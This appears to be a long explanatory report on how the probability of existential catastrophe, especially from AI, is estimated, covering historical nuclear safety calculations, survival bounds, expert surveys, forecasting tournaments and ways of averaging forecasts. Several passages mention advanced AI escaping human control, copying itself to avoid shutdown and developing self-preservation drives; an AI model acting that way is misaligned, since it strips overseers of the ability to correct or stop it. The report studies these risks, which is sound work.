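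The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that asteroids are an exception among existential risks because they are a purely physical system. This is true of the impacts, but the death toll also depends on harvests and governments, so estimating it requires judgement too.

### Igniting the atmosphere

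At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley of physicists planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could start nuclear fusion in the air. If two nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, made an estimate and found this extremely unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), so the physicists relied on theory when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report a year after the test.

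The report compares the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The three scientists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", so the reaction dies out at any value above 1.

Where they lacked measurements, they made worst-case assumptions that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch and that each reaction yields 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any likely reaction could. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, a minimum it reached at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or over 100 billion degrees. By comparison, Bethe (1946) put the air around an exploding bomb at about a million degrees. The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the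 Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

Bethe also checked the theory against the stars. Their centres reach about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements as air and water, but the fastest important reaction there would take millions of years to use up its fuel. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first bomb, did not ignite the air either.

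Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report by allowing a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they asked for more work because the experimental basis was poor. Neither their report nor Bethe's article gave a probability. They calculated a safety margin instead, which required only an upper limit on the fusion rate.

The probability people now usually quote for this episode, "three in a million", has a much weaker origin. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, traces it to a 1959 interview that Arthur Compton, who had run the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Horgan, Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn experiment, later repeated the figure as three in a million, and others have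 since made it three in 100,000. The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest.

As Buck's article is usually quoted, three in a million was the largest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. The famous number would then be Compton's limit, and the calculated figure would be unrecorded. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. In reply to a 1975 article that revived the story, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

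### Castle Bravo and reactor accidents

The 1946 report missed a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke note that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and that nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. The omission did not affect the report's conclusion, but a similar one in 1954 had serious consequences.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a sound theory with a faulty model. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 and treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuelled more fusion. Fallout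 reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Some of the world's best nuclear physicists worked at Los Alamos in both 1946 and 1954. In 1946 they only had to show that one quantity stayed below another, and they could overestimate every danger in doing so. In 1954 they had to predict the yield itself, so anything they left out made the estimate less accurate, and their range of 4 to 8 megatons covered only the reactions they had thought of.

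Nuclear reactors allow a different kind of check, because accidents happen often enough to compare with the calculated rate. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It used fault trees and similar diagrams to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and it estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011, power reactors around the world had run for a total of about 14,500 years, so the expected number of meltdowns at that rate was 0.7. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had wrecked five cores. If the rate were right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4%.

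The comparison is a little unfair, since Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. A more general weakness is that a fault tree can treat related failures as independent. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the power supplies of several reactors at once. Multiplying the probabilities of such failures as if they were independent greatly underestimates the chance that they happen together. In 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that Rasmussen's study greatly understated its uncertainties.

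### Humanity's survival record

A fault tree is only as complete as its list of failures. For natural causes of extinction, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, found a way to do without a list. They start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of lasting *t* years is

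e^(−μ*t*),

which is the continuous version of the survival formula (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the researchers treat any higher rate as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been 10%, and they think the true rate is probably lower still. If the record begins with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the second bound tightens to 1 in 870,000.

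Humanity's record of 200,000 years is evidence of a low extinction rate, even though only survivors can make this calculation. If extinction were very likely, the few species that escaped it would still see an unbroken record, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. Suppose that species usually die out within 1,000 years and that science usually takes a million years to develop. The rare species that developed science would mostly have done so early, after about 1,000 years, so they would see a much shorter history than ours.

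The argument fails only if developing science takes an almost fixed time of around 200,000 years, so that nobody could have done it early. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these spread across Europe and western Asia. They also compared their bounds with the extinction rates of other mammals, which are no more than about 1 in 560,000 a year according to fossil evidence.

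The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for just over 80 of those 200,000 years and has never lived with superintelligence. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, over four times the loosest natural bound.

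A short record of survival also rules out very few estimates of the risk. If a ten-year-old technology had carried a 20% chance of extinction each year, humanity would still have had an 11% chance of surviving so far. Ten years is far too short to contradict Hubinger's average of about 1% a year.

The bound is open to dispute even for natural hazards. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that humanity's survival record does not make these risks insignificant and that they may be much larger than earlier analyses found. One reason to take this seriously is that an asteroid impact could now set off a nuclear war, which was impossible for nearly all of the period the record covers.

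### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose a safety report finds that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X, if A) × P(A) + P(X, if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

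A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is a modest allowance for a scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. An argument holds only if its theory, model and calculation are all adequate. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out radioactive heat, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but used the wrong model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because two pieces of software used different units.

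Safety reports on particle colliders have had the same trouble. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying any stars or planets. One influential analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. That analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

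After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a mistake in the earlier risk estimate. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a large danger, though the correction depends on a complicated model of how planets form.

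Using several independent arguments can reduce the chance that they all share a flaw. A 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create dangerous black holes used three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails. The black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would long ago have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays, yet the Earth survives. If they lose their charge, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The analysis did not state a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

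The formula's weak point is the value it needs for the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this value should be, and the answer depends heavily on it. If someone sets it at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example drops to about one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for this always ends up with a guess. Ord and colleagues also address the possibility that their own method is mistaken, by applying the formula to their paper. Even someone 90% sure that the method is mistaken should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

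Allowing for error nearly always raises a very small probability estimate, because almost any other value is higher. With an estimate such as 10%, it can raise or lower the figure. If an argument for 10% has an even chance of being unsound, the overall probability could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, depending on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is unsound.

### The Compton constant

In May 2025, Tegmark asked AI companies to do a calculation of this kind and work out a "Compton constant", the probability that superintelligence escapes human control (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He hoped that if several companies calculated the figure, it would create political pressure for safety rules. PC Gamer reported his own estimate as a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would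 pose a threat.

The term comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in simplified settings, and how this changes as the gap in ability grows. They call the Compton story apocryphal and give its figure as less than 3 in 100,000.

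The constant covers only one attempt at control. If each attempt in a series has the same independent chance of failure, the probability of keeping control falls exponentially. With a 1% chance of failure each time, it drops to 50% after 69 attempts. A company would therefore need to know how often the risk recurs as well as how large it is.

Tegmark and the students wrote that their method would provide an estimate of the constant for a real superintelligence once researchers had evaluated it in more realistic settings, and they did not claim to have calculated it already. Whether AI can meet the conditions that made the nitrogen calculation work is a separate question. Even a reliable Compton constant would supply only the first factor in Baum's formula for existential catastrophe, the probability of the event.

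A shared method may not produce the consensus among companies that Tegmark hopes for. The influenza researchers whom Beard and colleagues compared used the same model and still disagreed enormously. If AI companies did agree, how they reached agreement would matter, because firms that put similar inputs into one shared method would get similar numbers even if the method were wrong. The three arguments about black holes, by contrast, would have to fail separately.

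## What do experts and forecasters say, and why do they disagree?

Nobody has a tested model for calculating the probability of AI catastrophe, so researchers usually ask people to estimate it. They have asked thousands of AI scientists, dozens of safety specialists, forecasters with good records and, since September 2026, AI systems. The median answers for this century range from 0.38% to 25%. Part of that spread comes from differences in whom the researchers asked, which outcome they asked about and how they worded the question. The rest comes from disagreement that months of debate have hardly reduced.

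### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. In autumn 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every respondent gave a probability for "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was 5%. Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a second question.

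| Version of the second question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |

These medians are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI overall. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But random assignment should have produced three groups with similar views, so the wording itself probably raised the median. People often find an outcome easier to believe when someone names a cause. Grace counts this sensitivity to wording among the survey's main weaknesses, and adds that individual answers vary so widely that most must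 be fairly inaccurate.

A median also barely reflects how high the highest estimates are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the broadest version of the question. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts still lists the results as "coming soon". Grace said much the same in July 2025, when AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* The latest published answers in the series are therefore three years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work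 on the most capable models. Someone could hold that policy view with a p(doom) of 1% or 50%, so the result doesn't measure how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is.

About 85% of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not respond. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the subject. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median estimate would still be 5%. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very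 little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, since hardly any of them can have been campaigners.

This largely rules out the possibility that activists produced the result, but it doesn't show what the other 17,000 researchers think. Even if all of them would have answered 0%, half of those who replied, or roughly 1,400 people, still put the risk at 5% or more. They make up about 7% of everyone invited. The claim that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk therefore depends on nonrespondents resembling respondents, but more than a thousand published AI researchers put the risk at least that high regardless. That is enough for one of Grace's purposes, testing the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

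Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The team worded the question to include outcomes that effectively end humanity even if some people survive, and several respondents wrote that they had something other than extinction in mind. Headlines that call the figure a "risk of extinction" may therefore overstate how likely AI researchers think extinction is.

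### Audiences that choose themselves

Who is surveyed can shift the average estimate much more than question wording did in the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to a version of Grace's broadest question from people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, and the median response was the 40–60% band. The paper suggests that this largely reflects who attended. The question also differed slightly from Grace's, with an added remark about "unimpeded" AI, and the two surveys were separated by more than two years of rapid AI progress.

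In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought most of the danger was disempowerment. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans left.

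People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, so a high median from this group was predictable. One critic added that the organisers had invited people who broadly shared their outlook, circulated memos by prominent figures and then polled the attendees. An organiser answered that many attendees probably filled in the survey before they read any memos. The attendees could still be right, since they have also studied the question more than most people. Climate scientists are also self-selected, but outsiders can check their models against measured temperatures. Nobody can yet check the 25% estimate against anything, so outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from study and how much from the beliefs that led people to study the question.

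### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more than people's first reactions. The 169 participants included 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. (Some summaries swap the two figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80.) Participants wrote out their reasons, argued with one another in mixed teams and revised their forecasts. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, because nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100.

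Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the institute asked separate questions about extinction and global catastrophe. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist forecast a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster forecast 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

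| Median probability of extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Based on the median forecasts, superforecasters placed more than 90% of the century's risk after 2050, while AI specialists placed a little over 60% there. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI specialists' estimates were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two that were much lower.

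Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence under Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. People risk less embarrassment by reasoning the second way when the outcome won't be known for decades. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

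Participants have more mundane explanations. They argued in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and spending 90 minutes on a single forecast. Just over half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who remained may not be typical of their fields, especially since concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the specialists had attended one of its meetups, versus 9% of the superforecasters.

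The institute also found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be because better judges see less danger, or because people whose own views are near the middle of a group find the middle easier to guess.

A side experiment with members of the public gives more reason to doubt the estimates than the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters does. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times smaller. Because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the experiment can't show which change had the larger effect.

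Grace doubts that this undermines the 5% from AI researchers. She argues that a respondent who believes the risk is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. Her first argument is weak, because members of the public, drawn from the same population, gave a median of 5% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other. Her second is better, because people with settled views and a habit of using probabilities should be harder to sway, as an employee of the institute also argued. But an effect far smaller than the one on the public would still matter. If a change of format lowered AI specialists' estimates a thousandfold, their 3% would become 1 in 33,000.

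### The 2026 panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The ninth wave of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered AI-caused global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecasts under two conditions. Under "slow progress", AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. Under "rapid progress", it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

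| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 support the institute's conclusion that a move from slow to rapid progress implies a fivefold rise in risk, but they don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the difference with the example of an election. If the Democrats win, the economy may be more likely to do badly the following year, but only because a bad economy helped them to win. Similarly, a world with rapid progress may also have fierce competition between governments and few rules, which would add to the danger at any speed. The panel did see some direct effect, since optimists and pessimists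 agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

Weighing the slow and rapid rows against each other requires a probability of rapid progress, which an earlier wave did not measure. It asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. In November 2025 the institute misreported the average answer, 23%, as the chance the average expert gave to a rapid scenario by 2030. The two differ because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and therefore certain that most will not. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the error.

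Forecasts depend even more on how severe the event has to be. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about this event, so their low estimates of extinction do not come from a belief that AI is safe. They seem to doubt that the harm will go that far. In the experts' and superforecasters' written reasons, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

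A separate Delphi study shows how a low threshold for catastrophe can produce alarming figures. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. But they could count an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm that is hard to measure. The other panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is for more than 800 million deaths, so the two results could both be right.

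### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI systems the same kind of question. Its paper *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model runs its own web searches and submits a probability with a short rationale, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute repeats the exercise every week and publishes the median of the four probabilities.

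On 10 September the median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The human experts gave lower figures of 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Harford gave less than 5% for 2050, and the weekly updates may explain the difference from the 6% median. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

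By July 2026 an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions, which is a reason to take these numbers seriously, but they are poor evidence of anything the human forecasters had missed. The models learned from human writing and can search the web, so they have probably been exposed to the panel's results and many arguments about p(doom). Their agreement with people, or with one another, is therefore not independent confirmation. All four models were also made by two of the companies whose products they are assessing.

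The institute also asks the models for forecasts that assume AI advances faster than they predict. When each model assumed a score that it gave only a one in four chance of being reached or beaten by March 2027, its probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42. This figure deserves less trust than the others because, Alexander reports, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

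### Combining forecasts

Summarizing a group's forecasts as one number requires choosing a way to average them, and for AI risk that choice can matter as much as the forecasts. If five people put the risk at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% and 50%, their mean is 13.1%, and 10 points of that come from the person who said 50%. Their median, the middle answer, is 3%.

The geometric mean of odds is a third option. Odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 50% becomes odds of 1 and a probability of 3% becomes about 0.031. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.0176, or a probability of 1.7%. With this method, very low answers pull the result down just as very high ones pull it up.

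| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 12%, 50% | 13.1% | 3% | 1.7% |
| The lowest changes to 0.0001% | 13.1% | 3% | 0.7% |
| The highest changes to 90% | 21.1% | 3% | 2.7% |

The mean barely changes if an optimist answers one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to that difference, and it falls to zero if even one person answers exactly zero, as several people in the tournament did. Extreme answers at either end have little effect on the median, which is probably why AI Impacts, the tournament, the panel and AIRO all report it first. But the median would also stay at 3% if the two highest forecasters raised their estimates to 100%.

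If you give each of the five people a one in five chance of being right, the rules of probability lead to the mean. Unlike the mean, the geometric mean gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after averaging. If a finding multiplies all five people's odds by ten, the geometric mean becomes 15% either way, while the mean becomes 35% if they update first and 60% if they average first. The median is also the same either way, at 24%.

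Another problem with medians is that they may not add up, even when each person's forecasts do. For example, three people might forecast the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and the chance of one from misuse, where only one of the two can happen. The first gives 1% for misalignment and 9% for misuse, the second gives 2% for each, and the third gives 9% and 1%. The median is 2% for each cause, but the median for a catastrophe from one or the other is 10%. A table of medians, like those from the tournament and the panel, may therefore describe a set of beliefs that nobody holds.

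### Why the two sides disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* investigated why informed people disagree so widely. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the specialists. Because the organisers chose people because they disagreed, the project could test explanations for the gap between the groups, but the size of that gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

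Over eight weeks the two groups read, talked on video calls and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the cause of the disagreement. The groups moved little even though they could talk face to face, so the tournament's clumsy format can't have been the main obstacle to agreement either.

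The two groups also didn't differ much about the next few years. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. Sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence that would change one side's views often had little effect on the other's.

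The groups even agreed that very capable AI will probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If nearly all of the risk comes from such AI, dividing each group's risk estimate by its estimate of the chance that such AI arrives gives a rough probability of catastrophe once it exists. That is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, so almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

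According to the institute, the worried group and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median answer for when AI will replace humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

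The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. At a constant hazard rate, the sceptics' 0.12% risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years, so they must expect either far more danger in later centuries or many outcomes that are terrible but not existential.

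These differences reflect different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of a widespread species unlikely. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. This is the reference class problem again, since both sides relied on accurate historical evidence. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps.

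One reader of the report thought this last difference was inevitable, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on argument. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, so this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against it. That is a reasonable objection, but those records come from questions that resolved within about two years, and over such a short period it is usually right to assume that little will change. The two sides disagree about whether that assumption still holds for a technology that might do its own research.

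Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that many sceptics don't know the case for concern. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off" a system that misbehaves. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for control and self-preservation. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

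The two clusters differed in what they had read. Only 21% of the experts knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew about it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

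But familiarity explains little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, both knew the terms and rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, so they may account for much of this small correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had participants read one of four texts, three warnings about technology and a neutral news story, and found no significant difference between the groups in how their beliefs changed.

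The other studies also count against Field's explanation. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. After 80 hours of work, the sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement* could state the worried group's case but still put the risk at 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some AI researchers dismiss the danger, but it doesn't explain why the sceptics who have studied it longest still do.

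### Why a market cannot price extinction

A betting market can't combine people's views on extinction or reward those who know most, as it can for an election, because nobody could collect the winnings. A ticket that paid out on extinction would sell for almost nothing even if every trader thought extinction likely.

The price of a ticket that pays $100 in ten years if humanity survives wouldn't show how likely traders think extinction is either. At 4% interest, $67.56 in a bank would also grow to $100 by then, and it would also be useless if nobody were left to withdraw it. Optimists and pessimists would therefore value the ticket the same as the deposit, and it would sell for about $67.56 whatever they believed. Pessimists might prefer to spend their money now, and enough of them could push up interest rates, but many other things could also raise rates.

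Prediction markets, as Alexander puts it, can only predict "observable events that let us give payouts to successful gamblers". They could cover an AI accident that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. AIRO also forecasts smaller losses of life and money, which Harford sees as an advantage because people can observe these losses and might learn something from them about larger risks. How much they can learn depends on the link between small disasters and very large ones, and the forecasters in the 2026 panel disagreed about that link.

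The tournament paid bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts, in an attempt to reward accuracy before the outcome is known. The institute doesn't have to wait until 2100 to score these predictions, because it can compare a participant's guess about the group's median with the actual median. But a participant who knows nothing about AI can win by knowing what other forecasters think, and would earn the same bonus for a correct guess whether the group's median was 0.1% or 20%.

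## How is a probability built from a chain of steps?

Most participants in the surveys and tournaments gave one overall probability of catastrophe. An analyst can instead break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. The steps are smaller questions, and data may exist for some of them. Two people who disagree about the total can also find the step they disagree about. But the answer depends heavily on which steps the analyst lists and how they connect.

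The method relies on the multiplication rule, which gives the probability that two things both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A).

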